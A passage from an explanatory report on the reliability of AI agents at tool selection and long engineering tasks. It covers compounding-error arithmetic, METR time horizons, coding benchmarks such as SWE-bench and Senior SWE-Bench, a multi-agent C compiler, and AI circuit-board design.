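Search also adds a new way to fail, because the model can't choose a tool that doesn't appear in the results. The search matches words in names and descriptions. If the buckling tool is described only as "linear eigenvalue analysis", a model that searches for "will this rod hold" may find the static stress solver and stop searching. Anthropic recommends describing clearly what a tool does and what it returns.

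A model can choose the right tool and still get its arguments wrong. For example, a schema can require a date without saying whether the firm writes the day or the month first. In Anthropic's tests, including sample calls in the tool's description raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%. This seems to conflict with the hardware study, where worked examples made two models stop acting, but that study used different models and put the examples in the general instructions. A firm should therefore test examples on its own model before relying on them.

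### When a model can choose tools unsupervised

Models choose and call functions most reliably when the tools are few, clearly different and fully documented, and the request contains every value the call needs. Under those conditions, even a model that runs on a local machine can get about 99% of calls right. At 500 calls a day, about five would still be missing or wrong. Whether a person needs to monitor the calls depends on how much harm those errors could cause.

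Models can reasonably make calls unsupervised when the calls only read information, such as a material's strength, and someone will notice a strange answer later. Unsupervised use is also reasonable when changes are easy to undo, or when the tool itself rejects most invalid requests, as the hardware server did. A stress analysis changes nothing but is riskier than it looks, because an engineer may build a part based on the wrong analysis.

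Before a firm stops supervising a model, it should test the model on the firm's own requests, run each request several times, and include many that no tool can satisfy. A test without impossible requests would have made GPT-OSS 20B look nearly as good as Gemma 4 26B, and made both look ready for use.

The harness should hold calls that delete files, spend money or start a machine until a person approves them, rather than rely on the model's judgment. Models almost never request approval unprompted, and warning labels on the tools didn't change that.

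## Do long tasks fail because small errors add up?

A model that gets 99% of its tool calls right will still fail most jobs of 100 calls if every call has to be right. This arithmetic is the simplest explanation for why a model that handles single steps well can't finish a whole design. It accounts for some failures on long tasks, but its assumptions often don't hold in real tasks.

### The arithmetic of many steps

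Suppose a job has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and a slip in one step doesn't change the odds in another. The model gets the first step right with probability $p$, the first two with probability $p \times p$, and all of them with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, $p^n$ is about 37%. The formula looks like pass^k, but here the exponent is the number of steps within one attempt rather than the number of attempts.

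| Errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate tenfold lets the model do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p},$$

or 69 steps at 99% reliability and 138 steps at 99.5%. An improvement of half a percentage point would barely show on a test of single steps, yet it doubles the length of job the model can do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tests of short tasks can for this reason make progress look slower than it is.

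Repair changes the result just as much. If the model or a checker catches and fixes 90% of errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and the 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. An average run needs about one repair. When the checking happens matters a lot. If a checker examines only the finished job and the model starts again after each failure, reaching the same 90% takes up to five complete attempts, because each attempt has a 63% chance of failing and $1 - 0.63^5 \approx 0.90$.

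A model can realistically catch 90% of its errors when the software reports them, but that rate is much less realistic for silent errors, such as swapped coordinates. If the model catches only 60% of its errors, the 100-step job succeeds 67% of the time.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To test whether small errors add up, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge that a long task required, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Models still failed as simple tasks got longer. Sinha and colleagues attribute these failures to mistakes in execution, not to an inability to reason.

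The errors weren't independent, however. Models made more errors when their context already contained errors from earlier turns, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models' difficulty with long contexts didn't fully explain the effect, and larger models weren't less prone to it.

Self-conditioning makes repair less useful, though it doesn't change the chance of a perfect run because it begins only after the first error. Suppose the first mistake raises the error rate from 1% to 3%, even if the model fixes it, because the record of the mistake stays in the context. If the model repairs 90% of its errors, the 100-step job then succeeds about 85% of the time instead of 90%. These rates are invented, but they suggest that a harness should sometimes remove failed attempts from the context, or start a fresh context with only the corrected work.

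Writing out their reasoning before answering ("thinking") reduced self-conditioning in models and let them carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. Leading models now do this routinely, so self-conditioning is probably weaker than it was in 2025.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task models can finish is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, which the model usually finishes several times faster.

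METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled programmers and other specialists to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve to the results. With $t$ as the human time, $T_{50}$ as the horizon and $\beta$ as the steepness, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}.$$

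| Model | 50% time horizon | METR's result published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | March–April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | late 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | February 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | November 2026 |

The recent values are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the model was solving most of the task set. In May 2026 METR warned that the set couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from The Information's account of that update,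 as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The updated set includes longer tasks, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But if the human times were off by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

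### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results follow the arithmetic of many steps. On this reading, the model runs the same small risk of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Survival analysts call such a risk a hazard rate. A constant hazard makes success fall the way a radioactive material decays, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

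$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

For a model with a 40-hour horizon, the hazard is about 0.03% per minute. An 80-hour task would succeed a quarter of the time.

Engineers usually need a success rate well above 50%, and the formula implies that they must give the model much shorter tasks to get it. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

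Ord has since given up the constant hazard. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard change:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}.$$

A constant hazard corresponds to $k = 1$, and a lower value means that the hazard declines as the task goes on. Every model had a $k$ below 1. Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that this had convinced him. Most models had a $k$ of around 0.6, and humans had one of about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but $k$ had hardly changed over the years. The table applies both versions to a 40-hour horizon.

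| Success rate needed | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, $k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

If the hazard declines as a task goes on, the model would succeed on a 160-hour job about 20% of the time, compared with 6% if the hazard were constant. But the tasks it could complete 99% of the time would be shorter than under a constant hazard.

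The bottom row of the table is too uncertain to plan around. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has about 230. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because estimating one would require many more very short tasks.

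Even the 80% horizon depends on the choice of curve, so a short one is weaker evidence against a constant hazard than it looks. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, that model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, whereas a constant hazard would predict 93. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 3 hours 8 minutes and its 80% horizon about 54 minutes, close to what a constant hazard predicts.

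### Random slips, or tasks a model can't do?

Repeated runs of the same task are more informative than the shape of the curve. If failures came from random slips, a model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks should have mixed results on nearly all of them. But METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore got the same result every time on around two thirds of the tasks. If every task had the same constant risk of failure per minute, that should have happened on no more than about 7% of them, given six runs per task.

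Much of GPT-5's failure therefore came from particular tasks it couldn't do, and small errors adding up can't have been the main cause there. The failures of customer-service agents on Sierra's benchmark were similarly concentrated in particular tasks.

This also suggests a less favorable explanation for the declining hazard, which Hamilton interprets as a sign that models overcome problems as they work. A model might rarely slip on tasks it understands and almost always fail on tasks it doesn't. It would then already fail nearly all the hour-long tasks it doesn't understand, so making tasks longer would add failures only slowly. The fitted hazard would decline even if the model never became more careful during a task.

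The time a person needs for a task is also a poor measure of how many steps it has. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. If every minute of human time carried the same risk of failure, the 30-minute tasks would be clearly harder for the AI than the 2-minute ones.

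Data from real work also fit the simple model badly. If errors only accumulated, doubling a task's length would square its success rate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help.

| Month in 2026 | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Tasks of 4–8 hours | Prediction for 4–8 hours if errors only accumulate |
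|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| October | 46% | 35% | 21% |

The longer tasks went better than predicted in both months, though researchers may delegate only the long tasks they expect an agent to manage. The kind of work mattered more than the length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

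Agents also do much worse on real work than their results on METR's tasks would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success and found that benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The benchmark estimates are extrapolated from a general index of ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, both horizons are in human time, so a fixed risk per minute can't produce such a gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas a researcher's job often starts with working out what the result should be. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

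### Cua-Bench: drawing circuits with a mouse

A test of circuit drawing shows how hard it can be to tell these causes apart. Snorkel AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI, wrote 25 tasks for KiCad, a free program for designing electronics. The agent worked by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Snorkel AI published the results in June 2026, and they come almost entirely from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a single run by the smaller Haiku 4.5.

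The easiest tasks were to change one value in an existing schematic (a diagram of how components connect), such as "change C1 to 2 nF", where C1 is a capacitor. The hardest required a complete circuit, such as a signal converter made from two amplifier chips, six resistors and six capacitors. Other tasks covered filters, timers, voltage regulators and motor-control circuits.

According to Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench*, the agent fully passed 4 of the 25 tasks, all of them edits to a single component. It passed none of the 16 tasks that required building a circuit from scratch. Snorkel AI calls this a "capability cliff" between editing and building.

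Small errors could produce such a sharp drop even if the agent had no separate weakness at design. The converter has 14 components, and the agent has to place, label and connect each one. If it handled each component correctly 80% of the time, it would finish the circuit only 4% of the time, and there would be about a 50% chance that it failed all 16 circuits of that size. The agent passed only 4 of the 9 tasks that weren't complete builds, so 80% per component may be too high. But at 95% per component, about half the builds should have worked, and a total failure would need another explanation.

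A shortage of steps is the least likely cause, though the evidence is only two runs. Both had a limit of 500 steps and still failed. That would allow about 35 actions for each component of the converter, enough to redo most components several times. Extra steps help only if the agent notices what is wrong, and in these runs it evidently either didn't notice or couldn't fix it.

The graphical interface probably caused many of the failures. Cua AI, which built the framework that Snorkel AI extended, reported in *cua-bench* (2025) that the performance of agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google varied tenfold with minor changes to the interface, even though a change such as moving a button doesn't make a circuit harder to plan. *UI-CUBE* (2025) similarly found that agents could operate individual parts of an interface but couldn't reliably complete whole workflows. A difficult interface also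 makes accumulating errors worse, because it lowers $p$ and the effect compounds over a long job.

Planning is harder to judge, because the builds needed more planning and more clicks than the edits. KiCad stores its schematics as text, so a fairer test would have the same model write the file directly. If the model then produced a correct circuit, the clicking was the problem, and if it didn't, better mouse control wouldn't have been enough.

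Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also an old model when the Cua-Bench results came out. METR had added it to its time-horizon page about nine months earlier, on 30 September 2025. Computer use has since improved. On OSWorld 2.0, a general test of operating a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. Neither score shows that these models can draw a converter in KiCad, but the finding "can't build a circuit from scratch" is about a 2025 model using a mouse, and later circuit-board tests are a better guide to what models can do now.

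### Which failures the simple model explains

The idea that small errors add up works best as an explanation when the plan is already settled, the steps are similar, and the language model can do each of them, as when it enters 100 components into a hardware database. A failed run of such a task usually contains one or two mistakes, in different places each time, so checks after every few steps should catch most of them.

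The accumulation of small errors doesn't explain a task that the same model fails on every run. Running the job five or ten times is an easy way to tell which kind of failure a firm has. If some runs succeed, better checking or a few restarts will probably help. If none do, the firm needs a stronger model, a different interface, or a person to take over the part that keeps failing.

Repeated runs can still miss a bad early decision. Suppose a model designs the wall bracket for a steady load, but the bracket will hold a vibrating pump. The bracket could crack from fatigue even if the model gets the next 99 steps right. If the brief doesn't mention the pump, ten runs may well produce ten brackets that pass the stress check but have the same fault. Raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% wouldn't prevent the fault, because the model made the wrong assumption before it took the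 first step.

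## Software: from single fixes to whole systems

Programmers have given models more freedom than most other engineers have, partly because a computer can run and test a program within minutes at almost no cost. All four levels of freedom occur in software. In work on an online shop, for example, a first-level task is calling a function such as `run_tests`. At the second level, a programmer sets the steps for repairing a bug, and the model carries them out. At the third, an agent adding gift vouchers can change any file. At the fourth, the agent writes all the shop's software from a page of requirements.

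In 2024 a fixed workflow beat agents that chose their own steps. By late 2026 agents were successfully changing large programs and had built a few whole systems, though the best-documented of these were rebuilds of existing systems.

### Fixing one bug: SWE-bench, Agentless and Devin

Most early claims about coding agents relied on SWE-bench, which Princeton researchers released in October 2023. Each task gives the model a real problem report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a patch, which the tester checks with two sets of tests, according to the research group Epoch AI. Fail-to-pass tests failed because of the bug and should now succeed, while pass-to-pass tests already succeeded and should still succeed. If the online shop had been applying discounts twice, a fail-to-pass test would check the new total,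 and the pass-to-pass tests would check that customers can still pay.

These tasks belong to the third level, but they leave the model little to decide. Someone has already noticed and described the fault, and the tests come from a fix that a person wrote.

*Agentless* (2024) did not let the model choose its tools or next steps. The model narrowed the search from files to functions to lines, then wrote several candidate patches. Ordinary software tested the patches and picked one. This gave the best result of any open-source system on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. By late 2024 it fixed 32% of the tasks with GPT-4o, at about $0.70 per task. SWE-agent, which let the model choose its commands, had fixed 18% earlier that year, but with an older model.

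Devin, which the start-up Cognition sold as an AI software engineer, had far more freedom. Three researchers at the AI laboratory Answer.AI gave it real work for about a month and published the results in January 2025. Of 20 tasks, Devin completed 3 and failed 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. The researchers couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed, and Devin sometimes spent days on approaches that could never have worked. Twenty tasks from one small team is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the Agentless results. Models of that period rarely recovered from a mistake, so letting them choose more of the steps didn't help much.

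### The tests that replaced SWE-bench

By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified*, a page that collects scores. The Verified set contains 500 tasks that 93 software developers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. Even so, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, so there is little room for improvement above 95%. METR (2026) also found that maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass, so a pass does not show that a patch is good enough to merge.

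Newer tests leave more decisions to the model or require more of the finished code. The table combines scores from Outlook Respawn (a games and technology site), Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (a page that also lists the leaders on other tests). The first two scores are from June 2026 and the others are from late 2026.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Score (%) | Model |
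|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported bug | 95.0 | Claude Fable 5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Make a change from detailed written requirements | 80.3 | Claude Fable 5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write a change good enough to merge into a real project | 49.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| LibraryDesignBench | Design a code library that other agents can use | 48.9 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Senior SWE-Bench | Build a feature or find a fault from a short message, to the project's standards | 39.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
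| SlopCode Bench | Keep extending a program as its requirements change | 32.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The tasks and graders differ, so only the broad pattern is informative. Scores also change quickly. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0, about 17 points lower than its successor.

Spending more on each task doesn't always improve results. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per FrontierCode task at its "High" effort setting. The maximum setting cost $44.70 and scored lower than the cheaper setting just below it.

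### Senior SWE-Bench: correct code and good code

Agents can score poorly on a benchmark because their code behaves incorrectly or because it works but is badly written. Senior SWE-Bench measures these two problems separately. Snorkel AI released it in July 2026 with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its 100 tasks come from 12 open-source projects, and most are based on changes made by engineers who had already contributed heavily to the project.

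The instructions read like a message from a colleague. One 549-character instruction describes a database log that keeps growing on live servers until someone restarts them, and tells the agent to find and fix the cause. A SWE-Bench Pro task that Snorkel AI shows for comparison is 5,888 characters long and names about 32 functions and other pieces of code.

Short instructions make grading harder because two correct solutions may use different function names, and a fixed test can call only one of them. When the task is to add a feature, a second agent reads each solution and writes tests to fit it, following an expert's procedure. Snorkel AI first tries this procedure three times each on the expert's solution and the unchanged project. It keeps the task only if the expert's solution always passes and the unchanged project always fails.

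An agent earns a "basic solve" if its code passes all the correctness tests. A "tasteful solve" also requires the code to meet a rubric for the task, avoid bloat, follow the project's conventions and compare acceptably with the expert's version. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge the last two requirements, and their average score only has to be above 2 out of 5.

All the models below ran in the same simple harness. The last column is the share of each model's correct solutions that also passed the quality checks.

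| Model | Basic solve (%) | Tasteful solve (%) | Tasteful share of correct solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8 | 39.3 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0 | 36.8 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 56 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4 | 27.7 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8 | 27.4 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5 | 2.1 | 22 |

Even the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote incorrect code in 38% of its attempts and correct but substandard code in another 22%, so correctness is still the larger problem. But the ability to write correct code doesn't always go with the ability to write good code. GPT-5.6 Terra solved far fewer tasks than Gemini 4 Argon, yet almost matched it on the stricter score.

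Top models failed more than 75% of the time at launch, according to Snorkel AI's July announcement. Better models explain only part of the improvement since then. Snorkel AI elsewhere reports a tasteful solve rate of 29.1% for Claude Fable 5, but the same model scores 34.7% in the latest table, so something about the testing probably changed. The judges compare each patch with one expert's solution, which could penalise a good design that takes another approach. To limit this, Snorkel AI calibrated the thresholds against human reviewers' verdicts.

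Snorkel AI publishes results for each of the 50 public tasks. About half involve designing something, and the rest involve investigating a fault or slow code. On 32 of the 50, no attempt earned a tasteful solve. The average tasteful-solve rate was roughly 15% for the design tasks and 8% for the investigations. Those attempts evidently came mostly from weaker agents than the current leaders, and about 25 tasks of each kind is a small sample. Still, agents don't seem to have found adding a feature harder than working out why someone else's code fails or runs slowly.

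### Zed's argument about mental models

Zed, which makes a code editor, had predicted trouble with that kind of understanding. Its August 2025 post *Why LLMs Can't Really Build Software* describes how a good engineer works. The engineer forms a mental model of the requirements, writes code, forms a second model of what the code does, and compares the two. If they differ, the engineer changes either the code or the requirements.

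Zed argued that language models can write the code but can't keep the two mental models accurate enough to compare them. They assume their code works. When a test fails, they guess whether the code or the test is wrong, and sometimes delete everything and start again. Zed blamed this on language models overlooking missing context, giving too much weight to recent text, and inventing details. Zed accepted that a language model could finish a simple job with clear requirements.

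Claude Opus 5.5's 62% basic solve rate is hard to reconcile with Zed's view of today's models, which implies that agents should do badly whenever they have to work out for themselves what a large program does. The model worked from short messages, many reporting only a symptom, about projects of up to 3.8 million lines. An agent doesn't need anything like a human's mental model to do this, as long as it can read the relevant files and run the program.

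The company's position has softened. Zed's *We're Not Building AI Features for the Money* (May 2026) says it is still true "to a great extent" that models can't build software. But its author now types perhaps less than half of the lines and rates agents as about equal at writing tests and finding edge cases. The post also contains a good example supporting the original argument. While building DeltaDB, a new system for tracking changes to code, the team relied too much on agents and got code that looked right but "fell apart" once they built on it.

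The argument is therefore out of date for single changes, but it holds up better for systems that have to grow. Anthropic's agents ran into the same difficulty when they wrote a compiler in early 2026.

### A C compiler from 16 agents

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language without internet access or a person directing them as they worked. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

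The compiler has 100,000 lines of Rust code. It can build the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg, and a version of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that starts on three types of processor. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents produced 140 million tokens while building it, or 1,400 for every line of the final program. A line of code takes roughly ten tokens, so counting their reasoning and abandoned attempts, they wrote more than 100 times as much text as they kept.

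In Carlini's simple harness, each agent claimed a task by writing a small file that marked it as taken, did the work, merged its changes into the shared code and started again in a fresh session. No agent was in charge. Because a fresh session has no memory of earlier ones, Carlini told the agents to keep notes on the state of the project, which partly substituted for Zed's mental model.

Carlini put most of his effort into the checks, because Claude would otherwise "solve the wrong problem". He found good test suites, kept test output short, and wrote new tests whenever a new kind of mistake appeared.

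With hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure. But the Linux kernel either starts or it doesn't, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having the harness compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel still worked, the selected files were fine. If it broke, the harness could switch some of them back to GCC and try again. Halving the number of possible faulty files each time finds one faulty file among 1,000 in about ten builds. This method also let different agents work on different bugs.

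The compiler still has serious defects:

- It calls GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Claude's own code for that stage came to over 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's.
- With all its optimisations on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with optimisation off.
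- It fails on some projects, so it can't yet replace an ordinary compiler.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these and mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. Automatic tests on every change, added for this reason, prevented some of the damage but couldn't make the code easier to change.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes his judgment that it resembles "a competent textbook implementation" more than an experimental research compiler. Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates implementation.

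### How many decisions were left open?

A textbook result isn't surprising, because textbooks explain how to build compilers. The C language has a published standard, the test suites already existed, and GCC could supply a correct answer for almost any program, so the agents had very few decisions to make about what the compiler should do. They had many to make about how to build it, though Carlini's brief settled some of the internal structure.

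*No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (2026) uses information theory to explain why this matters. Someone who requests "a login page" has left dozens of details open, and the model fills them with whatever is most likely. Entropy measures how much remains undecided. If a detail has several possible answers and the user wants answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, its entropy in bits is

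$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Suppose the login page involves ten independent yes-or-no choices, such as whether to lock an account after five wrong passwords. If users are evenly split on each choice, the request leaves 10 bits of information unspecified, and a model has one chance in 1,024 of getting everything right. If 90% of users want the usual answer on each choice, only 4.7 bits are unspecified, and a model that always picks the usual answer gets everything right for 35% of users.

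The argument is sound, but it isn't specific to language models, because a human programmer given the same three words would also have to guess. The outcome depends on whether the agent asks questions or shows the user an early version before it builds on its guesses. A model that knows the usual answers can also guess correctly about much of a conventional product, so the argument is strongest for unusual products, where the usual answers are wrong.

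Several impressive results come from rebuilding existing systems, a task that leaves almost nothing undecided in the requirements. When a company moves old code to a new form, the old behaviour usually serves as the specification. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe reported that Claude Fable 5 compressed months of engineering into days, including work across a codebase of 50 million lines. Existing behaviour is also the specification in Meta's May 2026 test of rebuilding whole programs. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains that the agent receives a working program and its documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way.

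*Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes a smaller example. The project's owner wanted a version of the Windows kernel in Rust and worked on it with several models over a few weeks. Claude Fable 5 wrote the core, about 5,100 lines, which starts in an emulator and passes the project's own tests. A follow-up, *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, explains that the real Windows kernel has millions of lines and that this one copies only its general shape. Fable 5 split the work into seven tasks, following the structure of the original, and completed them in order. The planning was skilled, but Microsoft's engineers had already decided what the parts should be.

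Claude Fable 5.2's operating system, from November 2026, may have involved more design. Rakt (2026), in *Cette IA a créé un tout nouveau système d’exploitation en 8 jours*, calls it entirely new and says it took eight days. That is a long time for a model to spend on one project, but it doesn't show what the system can do, because "operating system" covers everything from a student exercise that prints text in an emulator to Linux. Comparing it with the compiler would require knowing its size and cost, which programs and hardware it supports, how often people stepped in, and who wrote the tests. Even a new operating system can borrow from decades of published designs. The eight-day figure is therefore much weaker evidence about end-to-end design than Carlini's account, which includes the failures.

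### Extending the same program many times

Shop software that works on its first day will soon need to handle vouchers, then returns, then a second currency. Most tests end after one change, so an agent never has to build on its own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (March 2026) instead has the agent write a program and then repeatedly extend its own code to meet new requirements.

The study tracks two signs of decay. "Structural erosion" is the share of a program's complexity in functions that are already complicated. Complexity means roughly the number of branches, such as "if the customer has a voucher". Suppose a program has 100 branches, 40 of them in a few complicated functions. If an agent adds 50 more and puts 40 of those in the same functions, the share rises from 40% to 53%. "Verbosity" covers duplicated lines and wasteful patterns, which the researchers detect with 137 automatic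 rules.

Erosion rose in 80% of the runs and verbosity in about 90%. The agents' code was also 2.2 times as verbose as code from established open-source projects, which stayed about level as people extended them. Telling agents to write cleaner code improved the first version but didn't stop the decline. The 80% and 90% figures measure how often quality fell, not how far, and the models were from early 2026.

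The task is still difficult for newer models. On "Iso Solve", which judges each round of changes in isolation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.1%, GPT-6 Astra scored 31.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 29.6%. These scores measure whether the changes work, so they don't show whether the newer models' code decays more slowly.

Decay would explain why Zed's DeltaDB code fell apart and why the compiler became so hard to improve. It also makes long tasks less likely to succeed, since each careless change raises the chance that the next one fails. Carlini tried to counter the decay by assigning one agent to merge duplicated code and another to criticise and restructure the design. He judged the compiler's final code "reasonable", though well below an expert's standard, and the agents were still breaking old features when the project stopped.

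## Circuit boards and chips: from editing to complete designs

Fixing a mistake in a circuit board usually requires ordering a new one, which takes about a week even from a fast supplier, while a programmer can fix a bug and rerun the tests within minutes. An agent designing hardware therefore depends heavily on checks that run before the board is ordered.

In the Cua-Bench results of June 2026, an agent using a mouse failed to build any of 16 circuits from scratch. Five months later, a newer model with different tools designed three devices from short requests, and all three worked.

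### From an idea to a working board

A circuit board holds electronic components and connects them with thin copper tracks. To make a temperature logger that plugs into a USB port, a designer first selects the parts: a sensor, a microcontroller (a small processor with its own memory), and a regulator that lowers the 5 V from USB to the 3.3 V the chips need. The designer then draws a schematic showing which pins connect to which. Each group of connected pins is called a net. Next come placement, which is choosing where each part goes on the board, and routing, which is drawing the tracks, often on several layers joined by plated holes called vias. After the rule checks, a factory makes the board and solders on the parts, and someone loads the firmware, the program that runs on the device.

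The automatic checks leave large gaps. Many regulators set their output voltage with two resistors, according to

$$V_{\text{out}} = V_{\text{ref}}\left(1 + \frac{R_{\text{top}}}{R_{\text{bottom}}}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed voltage inside the regulator. With a reference of 0.6 V, 45.3 kΩ at the top and 10 kΩ at the bottom, the output is 3.3 V. If the designer swaps the resistors, it is 0.7 V and the microcontroller never starts. An electrical rule check looks for suspicious connections, such as an input that nothing drives. It passes both versions, because the connections are identical and only the values differ. The design-rule check also passes both, because it looks only at the geometry of the layout.

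| Stage | Automatic checks | A fault that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Part selection | A parts-list tool confirms that the part exists and is in stock | The regulator overheats at the current this board draws |
| Schematic | Electrical rule check; circuit simulation | Swapped resistors, unless someone simulates the regulator |
| Placement | Design-rule check for overlapping parts | The temperature sensor sits beside the hot regulator |
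| Routing | Design-rule check for gaps, widths and missing connections | A fast signal takes a long detour and arrives distorted |
| Manufacture | Cameras and electrical tests on the finished board | A solder joint cracks after months of heating and cooling |
| Firmware | Compiler and software tests | The code sends a signal to the wrong pin |

Ur Rehman, in *Teaching Claude To Design Circuit Boards That Ship*, argues that none of the usual checks shows whether a design will actually work, which is what an experienced engineer asks in a review. That depends on what the designer intended, much of which is missing from the design files. For example, a connector's wiring may be correct only for a particular cable.

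In *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test*, Pearce (2026) found that most research on generative AI for hardware had concentrated on chips. For circuit boards, Pearce names two obstacles: a shortage of specialised data and poor support for connecting models to existing design tools.

### Zener: a schematic written as code

Ur Rehman works for Diode Computers, a company in Brooklyn that designs and makes circuit boards. To connect models to tools, the company uses Zener, an open-source language in which an engineer or a model writes a schematic as text. The two resistors above might be written like this. The example is invented, but it follows the pattern in Diode Computers' *idiomatic-zener* (2026), a style guide for the language.

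```python
Resistor(name="R_TOP", value="45.3k", package="0402", P1=V3V3, P2=FB)
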